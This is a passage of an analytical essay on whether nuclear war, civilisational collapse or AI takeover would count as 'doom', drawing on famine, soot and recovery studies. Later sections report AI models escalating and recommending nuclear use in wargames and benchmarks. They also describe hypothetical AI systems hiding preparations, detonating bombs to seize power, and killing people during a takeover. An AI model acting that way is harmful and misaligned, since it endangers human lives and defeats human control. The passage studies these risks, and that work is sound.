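Without famine, even the full exchange falls below the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. Whether a nuclear war crosses it therefore depends almost entirely on famine, which depends on soot. Burning cities send up smoke, and rain soon washes out whatever stays low. Soot that rises above the weather, at roughly 12 kilometres, can stay up for years. Sunlight heats this soot and lifts it higher. It then spreads around the world, and the ground below cools. In the 100-bomb war, 5 million tonnes of soot reduce the calories from the world's main crops by about 7% over the first few years. In the full exchange, 150 million tonnes reduce them by about 90%, and farmland is up to 15°C colder.

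On the same assumptions, five Hiroshima-sized bombs would produce about 250,000 tonnes of soot. That is more than ten times the soot from the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020, but a twentieth of the amount in the smallest war the team modelled. Larger bombs would produce more, but a worldwide famine from cooling alone still looks very unlikely after so few detonations.

The famine figures are also based on the assumption that international food trade stops completely, and that each country feeds as many of its people as it can while the rest get nothing. If countries shared all their food evenly, wasted none and gave people the grain that now goes to livestock, there would be enough for everyone in the same models, even after the 500-bomb war. The estimate of 2.5 billion deaths therefore depends largely on the assumption that governments would not cooperate. After the full exchange, sharing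 would not be enough without new sources of food.

Other simplifications make the estimates too low. The team left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and the extra ultraviolet light that would reach the ground through a damaged ozone layer. The harm from ultraviolet light looks small compared with famine. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a regional war would cause thousands of additional deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia.

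The full exchange in the table may be larger than a real one. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, proposes 2,000 warheads as its large scenario and describes the use of about half of countries' arsenals as more likely than the use of all of them. If the amount of soot is proportional to the number of warheads, 2,000 would produce about 68 million tonnes. Interpolating between the last two rows of the table then gives roughly 3 billion famine deaths, a little under half of humanity. If doom means the death of most people, whether a nuclear war counts would depend on how many warheads each side fired.

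### Whether the soot would rise high enough

Some scientists expect no nuclear winter from a regional war. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares two studies of the same 100-bomb war. Mills and colleagues, at American universities and a civilian research centre, found that it would bring the coldest average surface temperatures in a thousand years. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), by Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, found that the temperature effects would be much smaller and fade within about five years.

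The two teams used the same climate model but disagree about how cities burn. When Reisner's team put 5 million tonnes of soot at the height that Mills's team had assumed, it got similar cooling. But when the team simulated the fires, they produced 3.7 million tonnes, and the vast majority stayed low enough for rain to remove it.

Reisner's team modelled its buildings and fuel on a suburb of Atlanta, partly because a weapons laboratory was reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target. According to Hess, Alan Robock and other critics calculated that the area that would burn had 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre, while a firestorm needs about 4. They also objected that the simulation covered only 40 minutes in dry, stable air, whereas the fires in Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours. Reisner's team expected weaker fires because cities in India and Pakistan are mostly concrete, and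 rubble from flattened concrete buildings can smother a fire. The team answered the criticism in 2019 with new simulations that used far more fuel.

A third study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, modelled individual plumes of smoke and helps explain the gap between the earlier results. According to ZME Science, it found that the world would cool by 1 to 1.5°C if the bombs burned dense city centres, and hardly at all if they burned suburbs. Both earlier results are therefore plausible for the targets each team had in mind. An attacker who wanted to destroy cities would presumably aim for the centres, which supports the more pessimistic result, but nobody knows how well a modern city centre would burn.

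Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, says scientists have divided along institutional lines since the 1980s. Those at weapons laboratories tend to doubt nuclear winter, which would make a first strike dangerous for the country that launched it. Ross thinks the laboratories' stake in the question has shaped these scientists' judgement. Such motives are a reason to check their assumptions carefully, along with those of civilian scientists who hope their work will discourage nuclear war, but they aren't evidence about how much fuel there is in a city like Karachi.

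The National Academies committee did not settle the matter, because it ran no models and did not estimate the outcome of any of its scenarios, which range from a single detonation to 2,000. It found the most uncertainty in the fires and in how people would respond. A United Nations panel should report in 2027. Until then, plausible death tolls for the 100-bomb war range from about 27 million to several hundred million. The Los Alamos result is much less reassuring about a full-scale nuclear war, because it covers only 100 small bombs.

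### The verdicts

| Size of war | Doom as the death of everyone or nearly everyone | Doom as a permanently lost future | Is it bad enough to justify action? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One to five detonations | No | No, unless they set off something much larger | Yes |
| Regional war | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Full exchange | No, though a line at "most" might include it | Only if survivors never recover | Yes |

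Even the worst estimate for a full nuclear exchange leaves about a billion people alive. A strict definition of doom would exclude such a war, because far more people would survive than the 1% left by the less deadly of Parfit's two wars. A threshold of half of humanity killed would include the 4,400-bomb war if the famine estimate is right, but not if the soot stays low or countries share their food.

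If doom means losing the future, then on Greaves's definition a war counts if it removes a large fraction of the future's expected value, perhaps half. If three detonations raised the chance of permanent collapse or tyranny by two percentage points, they would remove about 2% of that value, which would be a terrible loss but far below the threshold. A full nuclear exchange would count only if it made lasting ruin more likely than not, which depends on how well survivors could rebuild.

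Anyone who thinks a limited catastrophe is enough to justify action will answer yes in every row. But on the highest estimate, the full exchange would kill about 1,900 times as many people as the three detonations, so it justifies far more effort at the same probability.

### A global catastrophe but not an existential one

James Scouras, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that nuclear war is not doom in the strict sense. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019), he accepts that a large war could kill billions of people and set civilisation back by centuries, but sees "no credible scenario in which humans do not survive to repopulate the earth". RAND later reached a similar conclusion about an AI that launched every warhead.

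Part of his case is that several past predictions of how nuclear weapons would end humanity were mistaken. In 1942, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, until their calculations showed that this was virtually impossible. In the 1950s, people feared fallout. Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* describes people in Melbourne waiting for a radioactive cloud that has killed everyone further north. But by 1971, governments had exploded about 500,000 kilotons above ground in tests, equal to more than 30,000 Hiroshima bombs, and worldwide exposure had stayed far below natural background radiation. People then feared damage to the ozone layer, and later nuclear winter, which few scientists now consider an extinction threat.

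Past false alarms don't prove that the next one is false, but there are also physical reasons to expect survivors. The combatants would have little reason to bomb most of South America, Africa or Australia, and the southern hemisphere would cool less. In the model behind the famine estimates, Australia could still feed itself after the full exchange.

Scouras suspects that some campaigners describe nuclear war as extinction because they think this makes a better argument for disarmament than "the horrific cataclysm that it would be in reality". People who warn about AI face the same temptation. But Scouras uses "existential" to mean extinction, so his argument leaves open whether a nuclear war could permanently ruin the survivors' future.

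Some estimates of the extinction risk are astonishingly low. One puts it at about one in 170 billion a year. Most of the reasoning behind it consists of multiplying three numbers:

- a 1.3% chance each year that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war;
- a 4.2% chance that, if so, the world can no longer produce enough food for everyone;
- a one-in-a-million chance that humanity dies out if it can't.

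The product is about one in 1.8 billion. The estimate then averages this, on a logarithmic scale, with a much smaller figure based on the death tolls of past wars.

The last of the three numbers is the weakest. It comes from the observation that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in an ordinary year. A year of worldwide famine isn't ordinary, but the argument for using the number anyway is that wild mammals often live close to hunger, as starving humans would. The number could be wrong in either direction. Humans depend on power stations and fertiliser, which wild mammals don't, but humans can also plan ahead, store grain for years and live on every continent.

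A figure this small is also probably less certain than the model behind it suggests. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the reasoning has missed something important, and that in this case the true risk is one in a million a year. That possibility alone adds one in 10 billion to the yearly risk, 17 times the whole estimate of one in 170 billion. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median forecaster with a strong record put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.074%, and the median specialist put it at 0.55%. Both imply a yearly risk more than a million times higher than the estimate. These forecasts are not reliable either, because nobody has a track record at predicting extinction, but even the specialists thought it very unlikely.

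### What a war could lead to

Someone can accept all this and still see nuclear war as an existential danger, because extinction through blast, cold and hunger may be only a small part of the risk, and the other parts don't require a nuclear winter. A war that wrecked Europe, North America and Russia would destroy much of the cooperation the rest of the world relies on. Liberal democracy might not return, since its spread depended a good deal on luck. A state with a secret biological weapons programme might release everything it had when hospitals and laboratories could no longer respond. And if the war left one authoritarian government dominant while powerful AI was being developed, that government might use AI to make its rule permanent.

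Scouras offers some support for this argument, although he rejects the word "existential". He strongly doubts that the United States would still function as a constitutional republic after even a relatively limited nuclear attack.

The argument's weakness is that nobody has good estimates of how likely these consequences are. The researcher who made the low estimate would not be surprised if the chance that a nuclear war leads to permanent rule through AI this century were below one in 100 million, and has asked for evidence that a war would release biological arsenals. But even a small indirect risk could exceed the direct one. If a full exchange had a 1% chance of leading to a permanent tyranny, that would be 10,000 times the one-in-a-million chance of extinction that the low estimate assigns to a global food shortage. Given how much of the world's political order such a war would destroy,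 1% does not seem too high. The argument is convincing for a full exchange, and the low estimate is therefore a poor guide to existential risk even if it is right about extinction.

The case for counting one to five detonations has to rest on the risk of escalation. Scouras thinks any study of global catastrophe must include small nuclear wars because they make larger ones more likely, and he calls the taboo against using nuclear weapons "precious" for that reason. In early 2024, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus estimated that if a nuclear attack killed anyone before 2050, there would be a 39% chance of more than 100 detonations and an 11% chance of more than 1,000. If a war of more than 1,000 bombs killed only 100 million people, an 11% chance of it would add 11 million expected deaths, several times the toll of the three cities.

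The test case avoids this problem by stipulating that the detonations stop and the world recovers. People living through the first few days wouldn't know that. They could reasonably fear that doom had begun, and they would be wrong only because the war didn't spread.

### When AI is the cause

If "doom" means the death of everyone, a few nuclear detonations would not count, whether or not AI was involved. But the same three million people could die because of an isolated accident, because a president followed bad advice from an AI system, or because an AI system was trying to seize power, and what people should expect next can depend heavily on which of these happened.

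In the accident, a faulty system launches three missiles that nobody meant to fire. Engineers remove the cause by finding the fault and disconnecting the system, but the country under attack may still take the accident for an act of war. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated this problem with AI models playing the leaders of two nuclear powers. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen move with a more aggressive one, and only that model received notice that the move was an accident.

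The wider results suggest that having such models on both sides of a real crisis would be unwise. Across 21 games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no sign of a nuclear taboo. Threats led to escalation more often than compliance, and no model ever gave way or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. The games had invented countries and no human advisers, and newer models have since replaced all three, so the results are weak evidence of how often a real crisis would end in war. They do show that models can reason fluently about a nuclear crisis without showing the reluctance that has restrained human leaders since 1945.

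Keeping humans in control of nuclear launches won't help if a human orders one on bad advice from an AI. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach those humans. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers.

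Most of those recommendations were threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all. Inconsistency may be more worrying in a real adviser. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the prompts, so officials who asked the same question twice could easily get different advice. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences between countries may be strategically appropriate, and that no one should use these systems by having them choose from a fixed list.

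Payne found that GPT-5.2 seemed passive in games without a time limit and lost all of them, but when it faced defeat by a deadline, it won 75% of its games and was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. A government that had tested such a model only without deadlines might wrongly believe it was cautious. A flawed model is also harder to contain than a broken sensor, because other governments may be using it and its flaws will still be there in the next crisis.

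The deaths mean something different if the AI meant to cause them. It might destroy three cities to cripple a government, to provoke its rivals into fighting each other, or to distract people while it took control of something more important. More deaths could then follow the first three million. If the takeover succeeded and was permanent, people who define doom by the loss of the future would call the whole event an existential catastrophe even if nobody else died. If governments defeated the AI and rebuilt, as they do in the test case, the catastrophe would be limited, but it would have come much closer to doom than the accident did.

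People might not know at first which of these had happened. Suppose they had thought there was a 1% chance that an AI would try to seize power that year, a 10% chance that such an attempt would involve nuclear detonations, and a 0.1% chance that an AI would set off bombs for any other reason. After the detonations, the chance that a takeover attempt was under way would be about 50%. A clear record of a faulty sensor could reduce that chance to almost nothing, while signs that the AI had hidden its preparations could make an attempt nearly certain.

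Governments' immediate response should depend on how AI caused the detonations. After an accident, they should take the faulty system out of the launch process and convince their rivals that nobody had meant to attack. After bad advice, they should stop relying on the model until they understand why it gave that advice. After an attempted takeover, they would have to assume that other copies of the same AI had the same aims and shut those copies down first.

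## Whether survivors would recover, and whether smaller disasters add up

Even a full nuclear exchange would destroy humanity's future only if the survivors never recovered, so much of the dispute about doom depends on whether people could rebuild after a collapse. If they almost certainly would, humanity would still have a future after most people died, but not after extinction. If recovery is doubtful, a much smaller disaster might end humanity's prospects.

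GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator, associated some people who care most about the very long-term future with the optimistic view that humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction. On this view, preventing extinction matters overwhelmingly more than preventing smaller catastrophes. Few people have studied whether humanity would recover. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests this is partly because the subject cuts across history, economics and biology, and because governments have little incentive to plan for a future in which their countries no longer exist.

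### Whether anyone would survive a collapse

In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez, the researcher in that interview, published an analysis of whether a collapse caused by each of three disasters would lead to extinction within about a generation. She defined a collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial food, water and power, for more than six months.

| Killed at once | Other damage | Initial survivors | Survivors after the collapse | Extinction |
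| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | None | 4 billion | Millions to hundreds of millions | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | 800 million | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | Wrecked infrastructure, temporary climate change | 800,000 | Probably tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

Her argument begins with leftover supplies. Shops and grain stores would feed billions of people for only several months to a year, and she expects survivors to fight over them until far fewer remain. If only 800,000 people were left, even the scarcest supplies would in theory last 50 years, so the limit would be how long food keeps. Rodriguez thinks survivors would have between a year and more than a decade to learn to farm, fish and hunt.

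Survivors might not learn to feed themselves in time. Well-equipped European explorers died in places where local people thrived, including those on the Franklin expedition, who could not hunt in the Arctic as the Inuit did. Rodriguez replies that one to two billion people are already subsistence farmers. If a disaster killed half of them and only a tenth of the rest could keep farming, more than 50 million people would still be able to feed themselves. She also searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved the explorers, and found almost all of it. Learning from a handbook while starving would be harder than that check suggests, but subsistence farmers already know how to grow food.

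The survivors would also have to find partners. Rodriguez puts the minimum population for avoiding serious genetic problems at 100 to 1,000 people, though a smaller group might survive. If 800,000 people lived in evenly spaced bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. This estimate leaves out oceans and mountains, and fear of infection might keep bands apart for years.

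Survivors scattered across many groups are hard to wipe out. If each of *n* groups independently has a probability *p* of dying out, the chance that all of them do is *p* to the power *n*. Suppose each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000, the chance of extinction is only about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 it is 45%, and with eight groups of 100,000 it is 92%. Rodriguez thinks 99% is far too high for groups that large. At 80%, which she considers the highest plausible figure for a group of 100,000, the chance that all eight groups die out is 17%.

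The calculation depends on the groups' fates being independent, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If something has a 5% chance of killing every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. A drought usually spares other continents, but an AI system trying to kill the survivors could search for them. Her cases are therefore a better guide to the aftermath of a war or plague than to a takeover in which the attacker remains active. Even without such an attacker, she guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

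Some commenters found her analysis too pessimistic. One argued that a plague that killed half of humanity would also halve the need for food, and that the survivors could keep the best farms and power stations running. Another commenter replied that workers might not turn up during such a deadly pandemic. A third doubted that fighting would stop once there was enough food, because survivors might want revenge for the billions of deaths. Groups might also regain nuclear or biological weapons before rebuilding the treaties and governments that restrain their use.

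### Whether survivors would rebuild

In a follow-up drafted in 2019 and 2020 and released in 2022, Rodriguez asked how long survivors would take to rebuild an industrial civilisation if they fell back to hunting and gathering. She warned that parts of the draft were probably wrong. She expects farming to return quickly if the climate is suitable, because people in several regions invented it independently after the last ice age. Industrialisation happened only once, in Britain, and historians disagree about whether ancient Rome or Song-dynasty China came close. Rodriguez assumes industrialisation would take 10,000 years on average if history restarted from the beginning of farming, or 90,000 if Britain's industrialisation was very lucky.

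She then estimates how much faster or slower the survivors would be because of what they inherited:

- **Natural resources and leftover equipment:** 0.5 to 1.5 times as fast
- **Knowledge in books and objects:** 1.1 to 2 times
- **Population growth:** 1.1 to 3 times
- **Surviving institutions and values:** 5 to 10 times
- **Hostility to technology:** 0.9 to 1 times

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast. Rodriguez's best guess is therefore that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic estimate is 1,000 to 33,000 years. Most of the acceleration comes from institutions and values, the factor she calls "very speculative". Without it, recovery would happen at between about half and nine times the original speed, and her best guess would become roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

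A slow recovery is dangerous because something else might wipe out the survivors first. Let *T* be the average time that re-industrialisation takes and *L* the average time before a natural disaster causes extinction. If each has a constant chance of happening every year, the probability that recovery comes first is

*L* / (*L* + *T*)

Rodriguez puts the chance of recovery at 97% to 99.99% if *L* is 870,000 years, a figure based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. The chance falls to 32% if *L* is only 14,000 years and *T* is 30,000. But 14,000 years is deliberately cautious, since researchers are almost certain that the natural risk is lower than it implies. More seriously, neither estimate includes another war or other dangers that people create.

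Rodriguez has since become more pessimistic, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years. *T* could then be far longer than any of her estimates.

She worries less about fuel. People have already dug up much of the easiest coal, but one surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Survivors could also make charcoal. These fuels would probably be enough for one recovery, though perhaps not for many.

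Whether knowledge would survive is harder to judge. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and some 80,000 of them are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books there could last for centuries. But builders largely lost the ability to make concrete structures and didn't regain it until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. Small communities also tend to lose skills, because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers and a small group has few people who might surpass them.

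Survivors who rebuilt their factories would not have fully recovered if the new civilisation had much worse values or institutions. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* suggests that the effect on later cooperation might matter more than the immediate harm. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could also rebuild and still be permanently disempowered. Rodriguez's 97% therefore can't be used as the chance of recovering a future comparable to the one lost. If there were a 97% chance of re-industrialising and an 80% chance that what followed was as good as before, the chance of full recovery would be about 78%, which is still above the one half that Parfit's ranking requires.

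In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated civilisations that collapse repeatedly. Each civilisation uses a stock of resources and collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant, usually for decades, before restarting with part of its original stock. In one scenario, a civilisation starts with 800 units and uses 1.3 a year, so it lasts about 615 years. After 70 dormant years it regains 35% of its original stock, which is enough for about 215 more years.

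In seven of the ten scenarios, civilisation collapsed within 1,000 years in every run. Those seven civilisations were active for between 38% and 91% of the time, depending mostly on how fast they used resources and how much they regained. But Blanco and colleagues chose the values for both to fit imagined futures instead of measuring them. They also built recovery into the model, so the results cannot show whether survivors would recover. The amount of technology that survived a collapse made almost no difference, but only because the model counts any civilisation with resources as active. The simulation therefore does little to settle the worry about lost knowledge.

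### How moderate harms could add up

Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk by how a civilisation reaches the point of collapse. In a decisive catastrophe, one superintelligent system gains resources and uses them to gain more, until nobody can stop it. In an accumulative one, many less powerful systems damage different parts of society, and the damage in one part makes the others more fragile.

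Her main example is set in 2040. Fake videos and propaganda have made it hard to know what is true, criminals hack household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets crash, distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and governments are too busy with problems at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society without the earlier problems might have got through the same blackout.

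Suppose a society can withstand any shock smaller than 100 units. Each moderate disruption reduces that capacity by 10, and people repair 4 before the next one. After seven rounds of disruption and repair, the capacity is down to 58, so a shock of 60, which the society would have survived at the start, would make it collapse. The argument depends on harm outpacing repair, because the damage would never build up if people repaired all 10 units each time.

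There are reasons to think this can happen. In *The collapse of complex societies*, Butterick summarises the historian Joseph Tainter's account of societies that gain less and less from added complexity and gradually lose their ability to cope with war or disease. A food and water specialist in *Expert Assessment* (2025) warns that relying too much on any one technology makes farmers less resilient, because resilience comes from a variety of crops and techniques. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a related danger, a slow loss of control, but this loss could become permanent without a final shock.

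Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But most countries kept their food, power and governments working during the pandemic, and global connections also helped them share vaccines. Her reply makes a worldwide collapse more plausible, but it doesn't show that it would be permanent. That would require evidence that survivors could not rebuild, and Rodriguez's work mostly suggests that they could.

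Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh considers only feedback that makes the danger worse, whereas people also notice what is happening to them, protest, organise and change the rules. In the numerical example, they would repair more as the damage grew. This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth slide into collapse, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, because Jedlička also expects major social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

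Writers also disagree about what "catastrophe" means. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as using it for "a single decisive event", not for a combination of events that is bad overall. On Ord's usage, the catastrophe in her example would be the final breakdown, not the years of decline before it, though those years would still be the best time to prevent the breakdown.

### What would show that harms were accumulating

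If society is losing resilience, it should take longer and longer to recover from shocks of the same size. *Below the Surface* (2026) describes slower recovery and larger fluctuations as signs that an ecosystem is close to a tipping point, and applies the idea to the institutions of science. To look for slower recovery as AI use grows, researchers could compare similar power failures or cyberattacks over several years, measuring how long repairs took, how many other services failed, and whether staff could still do the work without AI. To show that AI was responsible, they would also need to compare places that relied on it heavily with similar places that did not. Steady or falling recovery times would be evidence against the idea that smaller disasters add up.

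*Below the Surface* warns that such signs produce many false alarms and often fail on real data. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 systems are losing resilience, and a test flags 80% of those and 30% of the healthy ones. It would correctly flag 40 systems and wrongly flag 285, so only about 12% of its warnings would be correct. A single warning would justify little more than a closer look.

Slow harms may also get too little attention. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that damage from everyday use of AI is harder to see than a single catastrophe. Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. This would help most with failures that look minor to each regulator but form a pattern across sectors.

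### Putting deaths and the future in one sum

Suppose a disaster kills *D* people and has a chance *q* of permanently ending the prospect of *F* future lives. If each missing future life counts as much as a death today, the expected loss is

*D* + *qF*

If a disaster kills a million people, the expected loss of future lives exceeds the immediate deaths when *q* is greater than one million divided by *F*. The table uses two values of *F* from the discussion of Parfit. The smaller is based on a 10% risk of extinction every century, and the larger is Bostrom's conservative estimate.

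| Future lives at stake | Value of *q* at which the two losses are equal | Expected future loss if *q* is 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 100 million lives |
| 10^16 | 1 in 10 billion | 10 trillion lives |

With *q* at 0.1%, the threat to the future accounts for nearly all of the expected loss in both rows. But the disaster is not an existential catastrophe, because a 0.1% chance of ending humanity's prospects removes only about 0.1% of the future's expected value, far below any threshold Greaves suggests. So someone can think that the destruction of a city matters mainly because of its effect on the future and still deny that it is doom.

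People who give no weight to missing future lives count only the million deaths. Those who do give them weight still have to decide how large *F* is, and there is less future to lose in a dangerous world. In *Summary*, Harris explains Thorstad's surprising result that efforts to prevent existential catastrophes are worth more in a world where such catastrophes are less likely.

The formula also leaves out some lasting effects. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, argue that on standard population models, measures that don't reduce extinction risk can have persistent benefits. If saving lives now has such effects, *D* understates what is lost when a million people die. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects to treating the future as either wholly kept or wholly lost. A disaster with a 10% chance of making the future 2% worse would reduce the future's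 expected value by 0.2%, twice as much as a 0.1% chance of losing everything.

### When a disaster serves as a warning

A limited disaster might also make the future safer. If it frightened governments into adopting safeguards they would otherwise have rejected, the risk of permanent ruin could fall, making *q*, the change in that risk, negative. With 100 billion future lives at stake, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would save 100 million lives on average, a hundred times the number who died. This would not justify causing or allowing the disaster, since governments could adopt the same safeguards without it.

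Governments have learned from disasters before. About 1,500 people died when the *Titanic* sank in 1912, and less than two years later governments agreed on an international convention that required ships to have lifeboat places for everyone aboard. Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, they adopted a treaty on warning other countries about radiation that might cross their borders. A near miss can also prompt action. The year after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground.

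But the two countries' combined arsenals went on growing until the mid-1980s. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had not stopped governments from wanting nuclear weapons either. Jedlička notes that the success of the atomic bomb project helped create the military–industrial complex, as money poured into research with military uses. In a smaller example from Rodriguez's draft, the president of Harvard asked the university's chief librarian after the war how to preserve a record of civilisation. The librarian drew up a plan to microfilm 500,000 volumes, but they dropped it, partly because they feared news of it would cause panic.

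A disaster can also lead governments to focus on the wrong danger. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) warn that an extreme terrorist attack could distract states from reducing risks to humanity's survival. The 11 September 2001 attacks led to stricter airline security, but they also helped build support for the invasion of Iraq, which was justified partly by claims about stockpiles of banned weapons that inspectors never found.

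Countries agreed on the lifeboat rules more easily than on nuclear disarmament because making ships safer did not leave a country weaker than its rivals. Powerful AI is more like nuclear weapons in this respect. If an AI system destroyed a city, governments might agree to limits, or each might decide that it needed a stronger system before its rivals had one. Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe was 10% beforehand. If there was a 60% chance that the disaster led to safeguards that cut the risk to 8%, and a 40% chance of an arms race that raised it to 13%, the average would still be 10%. *q* would then be zero, and the expected loss would be the million people who died.

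## How many people an AI takeover would kill

A successful AI takeover could not serve as a warning, because people would no longer control what happened afterwards. The number of deaths would depend on the AI systems' goals and on what they had to do to take control. If takeovers killed either almost nobody or everybody, it would rarely matter whether "doom" meant the death of everyone or of most people, because few takeovers would kill most people but leave some alive.

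Most estimates of these deaths assume that a takeover happens. Someone who thinks a takeover would kill half of humanity on average, or about 4.1 billion people, but gives it a 10% chance should expect about 410 million deaths. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. AI systems would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting attempts to shut them down.

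### Greenblatt's three causes of death

In the Redwood Research notes on fatalities, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about 50% of people on average and would have a 25% chance of causing extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. The notes are still useful because he gives a number for nearly every step of his reasoning, so readers can see where they disagree with him.

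Greenblatt's definition of a takeover leaves out cases in which AIs buy their power from people in deals that the AIs mostly honour. He counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years. He also defines death more broadly than usual, and would count people as dead if an AI rewired their brains so that they approved of everything it did.

He considers three ways in which people might die:

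- **Industrial expansion:** AIs that had won might build factories and power stations so fast that they boiled the oceans, or use the Earth itself as raw material. People would die as a side effect.
- **Motives to kill:** An AI might actively want people dead, or want to change them so much that it amounted to killing them. Training might leave it with strange preferences about humans, since humans feature so heavily in the training.
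- **The takeover itself:** Killing people might help an AI win or keep power. Failed attempts along the way could also kill many.

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| Motives to kill | 8% | 4% | No figure |
| The takeover itself | No figure | 5% | 25% |
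| All three | No figure | About 25% | About 50% |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion does not cause extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, or 22% if the causes are independent, and Greenblatt settles on about 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he thinks around 35% of people die on average. That adds about 26 percentage points, so the expected death toll from a takeover is roughly half of humanity.

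Greenblatt is least sure about the takeover itself, which he thinks could kill most people or almost nobody. A weaker AI would probably kill more, because it would have more to fear from people who fought back. In the discussion of the Redwood Research notes, he compares takeovers to human coups, which often kill few people because bloodshed provokes resistance. Critics reply that coup leaders want a population to rule, while an AI with robots would not need one. Greenblatt answers that an AI could build up power slowly, that a massacre before it was ready would only invite a stronger response, and that by the time it could kill everyone safely, it might have nothing to gain from doing so.

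Another commenter suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war and rebuild with robots afterwards. Greenblatt thinks such a war would kill well under half of humanity, below the worst famine estimates, and the commenter partly conceded the point. Even so, a takeover of this kind could kill hundreds of millions or billions of people without killing nearly everyone.

### How much concern would be enough

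Industrial expansion accounts for more than half of the expected deaths in Greenblatt's estimate, and his figure for it depends on how much an AI would lose by sparing people. He thinks keeping everyone alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. An AI would lose some resources during a short delay because distant galaxies are moving out of reach, but he puts the loss at well under a billionth of what it could eventually use. An AI that cared about people even that much would have reason to accept the delay.

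He gives an 85% chance that AIs would have at least this slight motivation, and at first a 20% chance that it would not be enough, so people would survive the expansion in 68% of cases. There is also perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would care much more than slightly, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, which raises the chance of survival to 72%. Because some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, he puts the chance that the expansion kills a large share of people at roughly 25%.

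The result depends heavily on the 85% chance of slight concern. One reader of the notes found the reasoning sensible but put that chance at no more than 10–15%. The table changes only that number, keeping Greenblatt's 15% chance that slight concern is not enough, and omits his final adjustment for AIs that do not want to expand.

| Chance that AIs care slightly | Chance that they care and it is enough | Chance that expansion kills a large share of people |
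| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 72% | 28% |
| 50% | 43% | 57% |
| 12.5% | 11% | 89% |
| 1% | 1% | 99% |

An AI might spare people because it has some regard for those who made it, or because others, such as aliens it expects to meet, would give it something in return. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which two parties who cannot communicate each do what the other would want because each predicts that the other will do the same. He attributes perhaps 60% of his hope to trade and 40% to the AI's own preferences. Readers who find trade with unseen aliens far-fetched therefore have reason to be much more pessimistic than he is.

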